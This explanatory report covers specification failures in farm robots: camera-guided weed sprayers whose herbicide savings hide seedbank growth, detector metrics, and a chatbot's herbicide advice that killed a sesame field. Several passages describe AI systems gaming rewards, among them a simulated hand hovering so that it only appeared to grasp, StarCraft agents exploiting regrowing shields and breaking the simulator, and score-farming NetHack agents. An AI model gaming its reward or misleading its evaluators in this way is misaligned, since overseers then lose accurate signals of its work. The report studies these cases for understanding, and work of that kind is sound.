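# Specification failures in agricultural and biological robots

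## What counts as a specification failure

A camera-guided weed sprayer photographs the ground under its boom and opens a nozzle only where its software finds a weed. If the farmer judges the machine by how much herbicide it saves, the setting that looks best will leave small and half-hidden weeds unsprayed. Those weeds drop seed, which gives the farmer more weeds to control in later years.

The sprayer did well on the measure the farmer was watching, and nothing in it broke, but that measure left out part of what the farmer wanted. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" to mean conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want. Specification also fails with mowers, harvesters, greenhouse controllers and cell-culture robots.

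The *goal* is the outcome the operator wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as herbicide saved or kilograms harvested. A *specification failure* is a bad outcome that happens because the machine did well on its proxy, constraints or instructions, but these did not capture the goal. *Specification gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, is the narrower case in which an optimiser finds a way to score well without doing what anyone intended.

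The "because" matters. A sprayer with a blocked nozzle also leaves weeds behind, but a better-chosen goal would not unblock it.

### From the farmer's wish to the open nozzle

The sprayer's owner wants a profitable crop this year and few weeds in later years. Those later weeds grow from the *seedbank*, the store of living weed seeds in the soil. The owner also wants things nobody would think to mention, such as no herbicide drifting onto the neighbour's beans.

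A specification can fail before anyone builds the robot, when designers choose a proxy for the real goal. Herbicide savings are easy to read off a tank gauge, while measuring the weed seedbank takes soil samples and time, so designers tend to leave the seedbank out.

A spraying robot's camera photographs leaves from above, in whatever light there is, so the software can't detect a weed hidden under a crop leaf. *Recall* is the share of real weeds that the detector finds, and to measure it, somebody has to walk the field and count. A machine that logs only its own detections has no record of the weeds it missed, so its log can show every detected weed as sprayed even when others remain in the field.

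The software then rates how weed-like each patch of green looks, and the operator's *spray sensitivity* setting determines how much evidence it needs to open a nozzle. At a higher setting, the sprayer acts on weaker evidence, so it kills more weeds but also puts more herbicide on bare soil. A farmer who turns the setting down to save money has changed the specification, probably without thinking of it that way.

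The last stage that can fail is the action. The machine may correctly decide to spray a weed and still miss it because the nozzle opens late, the boom bounces, or the wind picks up. This is an ordinary engineering problem. It becomes a specification failure if the machine's score counts each "open" command as a weed killed, because the score will then stay high however badly the nozzles aim.

Rudner and Toner name three points along this chain. The ideal specification is the full description of what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that penalizes slowness and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. In their view, it typically differs from the other two.

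*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, cites an analysis of failed episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a coded check that contradicted the instruction. It is also hard to judge afterwards whether a robot has done its task. On one manipulation benchmark, the best of thirteen AI detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. These figures come from test suites for robot manipulation, and there is little reason to expect success to be easier to judge in a muddy field.

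### Controllers that learn from a score

People make all the choices in the sprayer, but some other machines learn how to act. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number in return, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. The *reward function* is the formula that produces the number, and the *policy* is the rule the program learns for choosing an action in any given situation. For example, a greenhouse controller might open a vent and receive the value of the hour's growth minus the heating bill. Early policies can kill thousands of crops, and real plants grow slowly, so engineers do much of this training in a *simulator*, a program that predicts how the greenhouse would respond.

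Engineers can add limits in two ways. A *penalty term* subtracts from the reward when the controller breaks a limit, so the controller can still break it when the profit outweighs the penalty. A *constraint* is specified separately from the reward, and the controller must respect it. Constraints are safer in this respect, but somebody still has to think of them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained learning shifts the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints.

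The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the policy optimises the reward that somebody implemented, regardless of what the designer intended. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near its users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

Most later discussion of such cases goes back to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind. It defines gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The group had by then collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, faulty physics in a simulator allowed a robot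 that was supposed to learn to walk to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the second kind of failure also matters for machines in real fields, where there are no simulator bugs. Their argument seems right, because a simulator bug is one instance of an assumption that the designer didn't know they were making, and designers of field machines make many of those. They also warned that a stronger learning algorithm can do worse on a slightly wrong specification, since it finds intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. And they conceded that there is no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise, such as the move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that astonished human Go experts in 2016.

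*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, some through real discoveries and others through exploits. It divides the exploits into those where the system learns to game the training signal and those where it learns to break the intended limits of the training environment. Agents playing the video game StarCraft II did both. Their designers rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which have shields that regrow, so the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the designers patched this, agents later broke the simulator.

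### How a proxy parts from its goal

Economists had encountered the problem decades earlier. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several mechanisms can cause this, but neither version describes them.

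Often the proxy tracks the goal only in normal conditions. When a farmer compares fields, those needing the least herbicide are the cleanest, so herbicide saved looks like a fair sign of good weed control. But lowering the sprayer's sensitivity saves more herbicide while leaving the weeds in place. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They count a measure as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under a "base policy", meaning ordinary behaviour before any optimisation. In their traffic simulator example, a few autonomous cars help to regulate a crowd of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary driving. When a learning algorithm maximised speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic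 control and blood-glucose regulation.

A proxy can also measure one thing accurately and omit everything else. A *side effect* is harm to something that the specification does not mention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that reward terms for motion, effort and collisions are easy to compute in a simulator, and that conditions nobody measures stay unprotected. The distance between two objects can be calculated from their positions, but assessing cleanliness requires other evidence. On a farm, detecting harm to ground-nesting birds or soil compaction also requires other evidence, and both stay unprotected if nobody measures them.

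A specification can also fail because it stops counting consequences too early. A controller's *horizon* is how far ahead it counts the consequences of its actions. A sprayer that its owner scores at harvest has a horizon of one season, but its effects on the seedbank, the store of weed seeds in the soil, last much longer, so a three-year trial can show effects that a one-year trial can't. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in the dungeon game NetHack. Winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface, and agents succeed so rarely that rewarding victory alone gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore train them on game score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely.

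Finally, the machine may be able to satisfy the measurement without producing the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Similar failures can occur when a model does the judging. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained robot policies on a drawer task, using rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores robot behaviour from images. The robot succeeded more often, but it also acted on the wrong object more often. Five comparison runs instead based the reward on the simulator's own record of task completion. They raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (± 3.8) from the Robometer runs.

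An example with invented numbers shows how the highest-scoring option can have the worst outcome. Suppose a hectare holds 100 weeds, spraying the whole hectare costs $40 and kills every weed, and each surviving weed costs $1 in later control and lost crop.

| Spray sensitivity | Herbicide saved (proxy) | Money saved | Weeds missed | Later cost | Net gain (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | $20 | 2 | $2 | $18 |
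| Medium | 70% | $28 | 6 | $6 | $22 |
| Low | 90% | $36 | 30 | $30 | $6 |

The low setting saves the most herbicide (the proxy) by a wide margin but earns the least money (the goal). A farmer who had tried only the high and medium settings would reasonably conclude that saving more herbicide earns more money, because the two rise together between those settings.

Whether the low setting counts as a failure depends on what the farmer normally does. It nets $6, compared with $22 for the medium setting and zero for spraying everything. Laidlaw and colleagues set their threshold at the base policy, so the low setting is a failure for a farmer who normally uses the medium setting, but not for one who normally sprays the whole field. Any claim that a machine did harm needs a baseline, and many claims about farm machines don't give one.

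Random error makes all of this worse. Suppose that a measured saving equals the true benefit plus a random error. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that picking the highest measured values also selects for the largest overestimates, and that this happens with any inexact measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through this model and finds that the effect is very weak when the errors are bell-shaped. But if huge errors are common enough (formally, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the relation reverses among the top scores, so that a higher score goes with a worse outcome. Mud on a sprayer's lens causes a huge error of this kind, because the machine finds no weeds, saves all the herbicide and ranks first.

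### A test for sorting the cases

Accounts of machines going wrong tend to lump together things that need quite different repairs. Four questions, asked in order, separate most of them:

1. Did the machine do well on its score or its instructions? If not, the case is plain error or breakdown: a blocked nozzle, a false statement, a crop leaf that the software took for a weed.
2. If it did, did a learning algorithm or an automatic search find a route to the score that nobody intended? Then it is gaming.
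3. If no optimiser was involved, did a person choose a measure that tracks the wanted outcome badly? Then it is a poor proxy.
4. Did the measure do its own job, while the harm fell on something the specification leaves out? Then the machine lacked a term for that harm.

Plain error falls outside the definition of a specification failure, and the other three fall inside. Two of Rudner and Toner's examples show how the later questions work. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants by their resemblance to people it had already hired. People chose that poor proxy, and the tool marked down résumés with words such as "women's". Social media companies optimise their feeds for engagement, with no term for radicalisation in the objective. The feeds do engage users, but they also show some of them extremist material.

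These categories overlap. Gaming needs a flawed specification to exploit, so a case of gaming usually involves a poor proxy as well, and calling it gaming just means that an optimiser found the gap. Poor proxies also overlap with missing terms, and the practical difference is whether the repair replaces the measure or adds to it. The sprayer case in the table is a poor proxy that a person chose, because the amount of herbicide saved doesn't show whether the weeds died and the owner needs a different measure. A reward with a minus sign where a plus belongs also fits under poor proxy, if a bit awkwardly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't hacking, because the formula was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal.

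Gaming is the hardest of the four to establish, because someone has to show that optimisation produced the behaviour. The *CriticHack* comparison does this well by changing the reward while keeping the task, layout and optimiser the same. Some researchers go further and deliberately build a gap between proxy and goal into a toy world so that they can measure it exactly, as in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026). Showing that a reward could be gamed proves much less than showing that it was. Under one formal definition that Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, and practically no reward in use would meet this condition.

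### The sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu in Chuzhou, Anhui, China, lost about 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame after following a chatbot's herbicide advice. He had used the chatbot for about a year. He doubted its answers at first, then found them useful, and eventually stopped checking them.

On 10 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, a farmer asked an app about weeds in his rice paddy, then about clearing weeds and pests from his sesame at the same time. He said he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced an aerial spraying plan for the sesame with two insecticides and two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen. By the next day the weeds and sesame were both dying, the sesame faster. Chinese media put the loss at around 150,000 yuan.

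The herbicide that killed the sesame was fomesafen. Local dealers told reporters that it is for broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, according to *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng). Agricultural technicians said farmers can use it in some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying it over a whole field will kill the crop. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* adds that the US Department of Agriculture classifies sesame as a broadleaf plant.

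The test's first question is enough to decide this case, because the plan failed on the instructions as Wu gave them. He named the crop, the job and the method, and a request for how to weed a sesame field implies that the sesame should survive. On the reported facts, a farmer acted on wrong information, which is not a specification failure. The company's explanation is consistent with this. A customer-service worker told reporters that the app has no knowledge base of its own and assembles public information from the web, and that staff would look for the page responsible.

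Developers train chatbots on proxies, such as the approval of human raters, but calling every false answer a specification failure for that reason would stretch the term to cover every mistake a trained system makes. The chatbot's answer would count if training on such a proxy had caused it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions language models that learn to write long explanations because the model that scores them associates length with quality. Suppose the developer's records showed that raters preferred complete, confident plans, and that training on those ratings had taught the chatbot to leave out warnings that an earlier version gave. That would be gaming, because the chatbot would have done well on approval at the expense of the crop. Nobody has reported anything of the kind, and outsiders can't look for it because, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, nobody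 has publicly confirmed which product or model it was.

Wu told reporters that one word of caution in the plan would have stopped him. He had never noticed the small print at the top of the chat, which told users that AI output may contain errors and that they should verify it. That matters for deciding who should pay for the sesame, but it doesn't change what kind of failure this was.

### A thin record

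Nobody seems to have documented a commercial farm robot that learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The known cases come from games, simulators and laboratories, and problems on farms mostly come from people choosing poor measures.

The records that might show otherwise are sparse and contain errors. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Farmers* page listed only the sesame incident, though an editor could easily have filed incidents involving harvesters under another tag. Even reports of this widely covered case contain mistakes. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), a summary labeled "AI generated", makes the field six times too large, apparently by reading mu as acres. Tom's Hardware, relying on a machine translation, printed fomesafen as "flusulfasulfaether".

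Reports of agricultural and biological robots gaming their objectives may be scarce partly because it rarely happens. A sprayer with a fixed detector and a hand-set threshold doesn't search for a higher score while it works, so it can't game its proxy, even if the proxy is bad. Where machines do learn, engineers tend to catch the crude exploits before release, as Rudner and Toner say of simulator bugs. Researchers also seldom write these episodes up. Of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues gathered, 16 had never been documented before.

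Slow failures are the most likely to go unreported. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that show only over long periods or at large scale, and farms offer unusually good conditions for them. Wu's sesame died overnight, and he took the story to a news programme. When a weed seedbank builds up over three or four seasons, there is no sudden loss to report. The farmer sees more weeds than last year and blames the wet spring, and a manufacturer that spots the pattern in its logs has little commercial reason to publish it.

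## How weed sprayers save herbicide and leave weeds behind

From 2022 to 2024, weed scientists at the University of Arkansas treated soybean plots with See & Spray, a camera-guided sprayer from the US manufacturer John Deere, and tracked the herbicide savings and the weed seedbank. At the machine's lowest sensitivity setting, herbicide costs fell and yields rose, but by the third season the plots had thirteen times as many weeds as in the first.

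People chose the setting in those plots, so no algorithm gamed anything. The trial shows how a poor proxy can mislead a person and how long the mistake can go unnoticed.

### From camera to nozzle

Cameras along the sprayer's boom photograph the ground just ahead of the nozzles. The software estimates the probability that each pixel shows a weed, a crop plant or neither. If the probability of a weed is above a set *threshold*, the software locates the weed and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach it. The spray fans overlap, so one weed usually opens several nozzles. Another setting, the *coverage buffer*, controls how many nozzles open and for how long, so a larger buffer wets more ground around each weed.

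See & Spray has five sensitivity settings, and a higher sensitivity means a lower threshold. In 2022 the threshold was 0.4 at the highest setting, 0.7 at the medium and 0.9 at the lowest, according to Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*. If the software rates a patch as 60% likely to be a weed, the sprayer treats it only at the highest of these settings. At a threshold of zero it sprays the whole field.

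Avent and colleagues ran eleven field experiments in corn, cotton and soybean across five states to find out how many weeds each setting misses. They marked nearly 8,000 weeds with stakes, put blue dye in the tank, and checked each marked weed for dye after the sprayer passed. For pigweed seedlings 2.5 cm tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, the chance of being sprayed was 91% at the highest setting, 73% at medium and 53% at the lowest. The setting predicted whether a weed was hit better than its species, size or position. Larger weeds were easier to hit, and width mattered more than height, probably because the cameras point down.

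The sprayer hit some weeds it had not detected. When it detects a weed, it opens several wide nozzles, which can also wet an undetected weed beside it. Narrower nozzles would save more herbicide but would probably hit fewer undetected weeds.

A seedling that the sprayer misses may be too large to kill at the next spraying. Palmer amaranth, the pigweed that troubles US row-crop growers most, can grow 29 cm in a week, and growers usually wait about two weeks before spraying again. Glufosinate, one of the main soybean herbicides in these trials, tends to work poorly on plants over 8 cm.

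Avent and colleagues recommend the lowest setting for jobs where only large weeds matter, such as removing crop plants that have sprouted from last year's spilled seed, and not for ordinary weed control. But the operator's display shows only a scale from lowest to highest, without the threshold or the chance of hitting a weed of a given size, and John Deere can change the thresholds from year to year. Avent and colleagues suggest letting the operator choose a weed size and having the software pick a threshold that gives a better than 90% chance of treating it. That would be a better specification because it would state the result the farmer wants. John Deere has updated the system since 2022, so current hit rates may be higher.

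### Three seasons in Arkansas

*Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports the three-year trial, held at a research station in Keiser, Arkansas. It compared broadcast spraying, which covers the whole plot, with See & Spray at its highest and lowest settings. Each treatment was applied to the same six plots every year, each 67 m long and eight crop rows wide. The sprayer was a ten-nozzle research version of the commercial machine and ran the same detection software as commercial sprayers each year.

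Every plot received the same broadcast herbicides at planting, including flumioxazin and pyroxasulfone, two *residual* herbicides that stay in the soil and stop seedlings from establishing. Two more applications followed after the weeds had come up. The first, 19 to 39 days after planting, combined glufosinate and glyphosate, which kill standing weeds, with the residual S-metolachlor. The second, 11 to 21 days later, combined glufosinate with another residual, acetochlor. In the See & Spray plots, the machine applied the full mixtures only where it detected weeds. The lowest setting could therefore result in more weeds both by missing standing weeds and by leaving more soil without a fresh residual.

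Measuring the seedbank was laborious. The team took 20 soil samples from each plot at the start and again after the last harvest, spread the soil in greenhouse trays, and counted and pulled the seedlings that came up over four weeks. Then they froze the trays for two weeks to prompt more seeds to sprout. They went through this cycle four times.

| Result | Broadcast | Highest setting | Lowest setting |
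|---|---|---|---|
| Ground sprayed, first application after emergence | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Ground sprayed, second application | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Cost of both applications, per hectare | $227.22 | $140.89 | $118.57 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
| Palmer amaranth able to set seed at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Rise in Palmer amaranth seedbank over three years, seedlings per m² | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |

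A farmer considering only cost and yield would pick the lowest setting. It yielded about 4 bushels an acre more than broadcast spraying. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) attributes the difference to less herbicide injury to the soybeans. Avent and colleagues suggest a similar cause but call the result difficult to explain. The two See & Spray settings differed in area sprayed only at the first application, so any benefit would have to come from that pass.

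The extra herbicide saving also came almost entirely from the first application. By the second, the lowest setting was spraying nearly as much ground as the highest, and many of the weeds it had missed earlier were now too large to kill. Jason Norsworthy, who led the research, told Lovett that these survivors produced the seed that built up the seedbank.

For the other two treatments, broadcast spraying and the highest setting, the paper's abstract reports no seedbank increase, but its results show the rises in the table and weed density growing 67% a year under both. The most likely explanation is that these increases were too small, relative to the variation between plots, to be statistically significant. Avent and colleagues also couldn't rule out that seed had spread between plots, for instance in chaff blown from the harvester. If seed did spread out of the weediest plots, the real difference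 between the settings is larger than they measured.

The study covered only one site, with tilled soil and a strong residual herbicide at planting, and results elsewhere could differ a lot. The United Soybean Board and Blue River Technology, the John Deere subsidiary behind See & Spray, funded the work. If anything, that funding makes the bad result for the lowest setting more believable.

### What one season's saving can cost

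Herbicide savings and soybean yield are measured separately each year, but the seedbank, the weed seeds in the soil, carries over from one year to the next.

In the plots at the lowest setting, weed density averaged 867 plants per hectare in the first year, 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third, growing by an average factor of about 3.6 a year. Lovett's earlier article for the university gives a slightly higher rate, a rise of 280% a year, which is a factor of 3.8. At the highest setting, density grew by a factor of about 1.67 a year. Dividing 3.6 by 1.67 suggests that a farmer who uses the lowest setting for one season, instead of the highest, has about 2.2 times as many weeds the next year. If the weeds then multiply at the same rate in both cases, the field stays about 2.2 times as weedy until something reduces their numbers.

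The lowest setting saved $22.32 per hectare per season compared with the highest. An extra herbicide application would cost about $49 per hectare, based on Lovett's average herbicide price of $20 an acre. Nobody has measured how many extra applications the additional weeds would require, so the table below uses three assumed values. The last column adds the value of the lowest setting's yield advantage over the highest, 130 kg per hectare, at an assumed price of $0.40 per kg. All amounts are per hectare. Not discounting later years is also an assumption.

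| Extra applications over all later seasons (assumed) | Net gain from one season at the lowest setting, herbicide only | Net gain including yield (assumed price) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22 | $74 |
| 1 | −$27 | $25 |
| 2 | −$77 | −$25 |

If only herbicide is counted, one extra application at any later date costs more than the saving. The yield gain, if it is real, would cover one extra application but not two. Even this may be too favorable, because each broadcast application in the trial cost about $114 per hectare including machinery. At that price, one extra application would cancel both the herbicide saving and the yield gain.

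The table also leaves out resistance. Every additional weed exposed to herbicide is another chance for a resistant plant to survive and breed, and Arkansas already has a Palmer amaranth population resistant to seven types of postemergence herbicide. Over time, camera-guided spraying might also select for weeds that look like the crop. The university's statewide estimates, which Lovett reports, show how much the setting matters. Proper use of See & Spray could save Arkansas soybean growers $1.6 million to $48 million a year, while improper use could cost them more than $60 million a year in resistance or additional spraying.

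### Payment by the unsprayed acre

The manufacturer's revenue also depends on the proxy. Under the pricing that John Deere (2025) describes, customers pay $5 for each acre of crop that See & Spray leaves unsprayed, so they owe no fee if the machine sprays everything. However, the ground under a missed weed also counts as unsprayed, so a sprayer that misses more weeds brings in a higher fee.

Based on the areas sprayed in the Arkansas trial, the lowest setting would have earned John Deere only about $2.20 more per hectare each season than the highest. Nothing suggests that the company chooses its thresholds to earn more. From the 2026 season, customers can instead buy an unlimited annual licence, under which the company's revenue doesn't depend on the setting.

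The US Environmental Protection Agency has also proposed giving farmers credit for spraying less ground. Farmers may need mitigation points to use some herbicides near endangered species, and targeted spraying would be one way to earn them. Area sprayed is a much better proxy for protecting those species, since unsprayed herbicide can't reach a protected plant. In the Arkansas trial, both settings qualified for the same two points, so a farmer would have earned no extra points by choosing the lowest setting.

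Far more data exist on savings than on surviving weeds. *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray™ Technology*, a university fact sheet for growers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, estimates what a buyer can expect to save. It uses results John Deere supplied from about 16,000 commercial fields, where See & Spray machines covered 1.26 million acres and sprayed 524,000 of them. The fact sheet warns that the machines miss small weeds at lower sensitivity settings, but it gives no count of the weeds left in those fields.

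### A detector's score and a sprayer's results

Engineers choose a proxy of their own before the sprayer reaches a farm. They usually compare weed detectors by *mean average precision*, or mAP, a standard score for software that draws boxes around objects in images. A box counts as correct if it overlaps closely enough with one that a person drew around the same weed. Precision is the share of the software's boxes that are correct. As the software accepts boxes that it is less sure of, its recall rises because it finds more of the real weeds, but its precision usually falls. Average precision combines the two:

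AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth step. Engineers calculate mAP by averaging the result over several overlap thresholds, typically ten, from 0.5 to 0.95.

mAP measures the wrong kind of accuracy for a sprayer. A precision nozzle typically wets a strip around 10 cm wide, so a loosely drawn box can often guide the spray to a weed just as well as a tight one. mAP also doesn't account for how much herbicide a false alarm wastes. A false alarm right beside a real weed wastes almost none, because the spray would have covered that spot anyway, while one on bare soil opens a nozzle where there is nothing to kill.

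Darbyshire, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture*, propose two measures that are closer to what a sprayer has to do. *Weed coverage rate* is the percentage of weeds that lie wholly inside the area the sprayer would wet. *Area sprayed* is the percentage of all the ground in the images that the sprayer would wet. To calculate both, the researchers divide each image into strips, one per nozzle, and count a nozzle as open wherever the detector's bounding box touches its strip.

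In a first version of the paper, Salazar Gomez, Darbyshire and colleagues (2021) tested seven detectors on sugar beet images from Belgium and from Lincoln, England. The table compares three of them, with three nozzles per image.

| Images | Detector | mAP for weeds | Weed coverage rate | Area sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | YOLOv5m | 81.7 | 88.8% | 33.0% |
| Belgium | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 59.5 | 85.8% | 17.1% |
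| Lincoln | YOLOv5m | 34.6 | 98.9% | 68.6% |
| Lincoln | SSD | 20.8 | 96.9% | 35.4% |

An engineer who chose a detector by mAP would pick YOLOv5m on both sets of images. On the Lincoln images, YOLOv5m would treat two more weeds in every hundred than SSD, the detector with the lowest mAP, but spray nearly twice as much ground. Comparing fields by mAP is even more misleading. YOLOv5m had a far lower mAP on the Lincoln images than on the Belgian ones, yet it covered more of the weeds, largely because it sprayed most of the field. In the later version, Darbyshire and colleagues found almost no correlation between mAP and coverage on the Belgian images and a weak one on the Lincoln images.

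The study's main result is that a sprayer could treat 93% of weeds while spraying 30% of the area. This falls short of the study's own standard for targeted spraying, which is a hit rate close to that of broadcast spraying, or about 98%. In the 2021 results, YOLOv5m reached 98.7% on the Lincoln images with four narrow nozzles, but it had to spray 55% of the area.

Weed coverage rate is a clear improvement, but it is still a proxy. The calculation leaves out wind drift and the time a nozzle takes to open. A Palmer amaranth that could shed hundreds of thousands of seeds counts the same as a weed that is easy to kill next year. The rate also covers only the weeds that a person could see and label in the image.

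Hidden weeds made late targeted spraying less effective in a German trial. Allmendinger, Spaeth and colleagues (2024), in *Agronomic and Technical Evaluation of Herbicide Spot Spraying in Maize*, mapped weeds in four maize fields from a drone and loaded the maps into a sprayer. The detection software correctly identified 94% of the weeds that people had marked in the same drone images. Early targeted spraying reduced weed density by 86% and used 47% less herbicide than broadcast spraying, which did no better against the weeds. Targeted spraying later, when the maize had six to eight leaves, reduced weed density by only 20%.

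Rain had brought up new seedlings, and the maize leaves probably hid many of them from the drone. A person checking the images couldn't have marked those seedlings either, so missing them couldn't lower the software's score. The maps were also two to four days old when the sprayer used them, which may have made things worse. Missing the seedlings was a detection error, but using the 94% score to predict weed control would have meant relying on a poor proxy. Yield didn't reveal the problem either, because it didn't differ significantly between treatments, even in plots with no weed control.

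### Where targeted spraying worked

Most trials of these machines have gone well. In 2021 and 2022, the Arkansas group and researchers from Blue River Technology ran four one-season soybean trials in Arkansas and Mississippi, with See & Spray's sensitivity set between today's medium and high settings. Targeted spraying reduced herbicide use by an average of 62% at planting, 28% at the first application after emergence and 37% at the second, though the savings varied widely. By the end of the season, control of every weed species was at least 98% with every method, and the targeted treatments were never more than one percentage point behind broadcast spraying. In Nebraska, according to Avent and colleagues, See & Spray at its highest detection level controlled 92% of waterhemp, another pigweed, and broadcast spraying controlled 91%.

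Other manufacturers' machines have done well too. The Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) covers trials in Kansas and Illinois of ONE SMART SPRAY, a system from Bosch and BASF. Anita Dille, one of the researchers, said the sprayer showed it could cut herbicide costs without compromising weed control.

ONE SMART SPRAY has three settings, "Efficacy", "Balanced" and "Savings", named for what each favours. K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* reports that in a 2023 study at Kansas State University, all three cost less than broadcast spraying, by an average of $50 an acre in soybean and $17 in corn. The study also compared four herbicide programmes. The cheapest used only targeted spraying, with no broadcast residual herbicides, and it controlled weeds less well.

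These results are consistent with the three-year trial. In the Arkansas study, the highest setting controlled weeds about as well as broadcast spraying and cost $86 less per hectare, so a farmer can get most of the saving without the extra weeds. But one-season trials could have missed the same problem developing more slowly.

### When the farmer accepts the risk

Some growers knowingly choose the lowest setting. In 2025 John Wallace, a weed scientist at Penn State University, compared targeted and broadcast spraying in strips of commercial soybean fields in central Pennsylvania. He used the lowest sensitivity and told Temple, in *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns*, that this meant the producer accepted some risk of missing weeds in return for the largest saving. In the targeted strips, the sprayer treated only about 10% of the ground and herbicide reached 83% of the weeds,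 compared with 97% in the broadcast strips.

Before harvest, Wallace's team found more surviving weeds in the targeted strips, but most were only 2 to 4 inches (5 to 10 cm) tall and few had grown through the soybean canopy. They were too small to compete much with the crop but still produced some seed. The fields had a mixture of weed species, and a good herbicide programme at planting had already controlled many of them.

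If a grower wants the cheapest adequate weed control this year and knowingly accepts some more weeds next year, the machine has delivered what the grower wanted. So on the evidence so far, the Pennsylvania strips are a trade-off, possibly a sensible one, rather than a specification failure.

That reasoning depends on what the grower knew. A grower who accepts "some risk of escapes" has not necessarily accepted that weeds may multiply by 3.6 every year, and See & Spray's display shows neither the risk nor the growth rate. A fair test is whether the grower would choose the same setting after seeing several years of weed counts. A tenant in the last year of a lease might well keep it, but an owner who expected a few surviving weeds and got the Arkansas result would probably change it. For that owner, the low setting is a specification failure, even though the owner selected it.

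A grower also can't accept the risk on behalf of the neighbours. Palmer amaranth can spread more than 5 m sideways in a year on its own, and resistant weeds can spread to neighbouring farms. Harm to those farms is a side effect, whatever risk the sprayer's owner has accepted.

It isn't clear how many farmers use the lowest setting. Wallace also collected data from about 75 Pennsylvania fields belonging to early adopters, who typically used medium. From 2027, John Deere's sprayers will map weed pressure on every pass at no extra charge, according to AgWeb's *John Deere Announces Updates to See & Spray*. The maps will presumably leave out weeds that the cameras miss, but many of those weeds' offspring will be visible the following year, so a farmer could compare the two years' maps to see whether the seedbank is growing.

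## Misleading scores in plant-disease classifiers and mastitis alarms

Developers of disease detectors, like those of weed detectors, compare their systems by test-set scores. Farmers want a detector that finds sick plants or cows early enough to treat them, without wasting treatment on healthy ones. A detector with a high score may still fail at this, either because it learned a cue unrelated to disease or because its testers made choices that inflated the score. Leaf-disease classifiers are the best-studied example of the first problem. The second is common in research on milking robots, which have to detect udder infections with nobody watching.

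### Eight pixels of background

PlantVillage, published in 2015, is the most studied collection of plant-disease photographs. It holds 54,305 pictures of single leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "potato late blight" and "potato healthy". Its makers picked the leaves, placed each one against a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single camera. Most papers that train classifiers on these pictures report accuracy above 98%.

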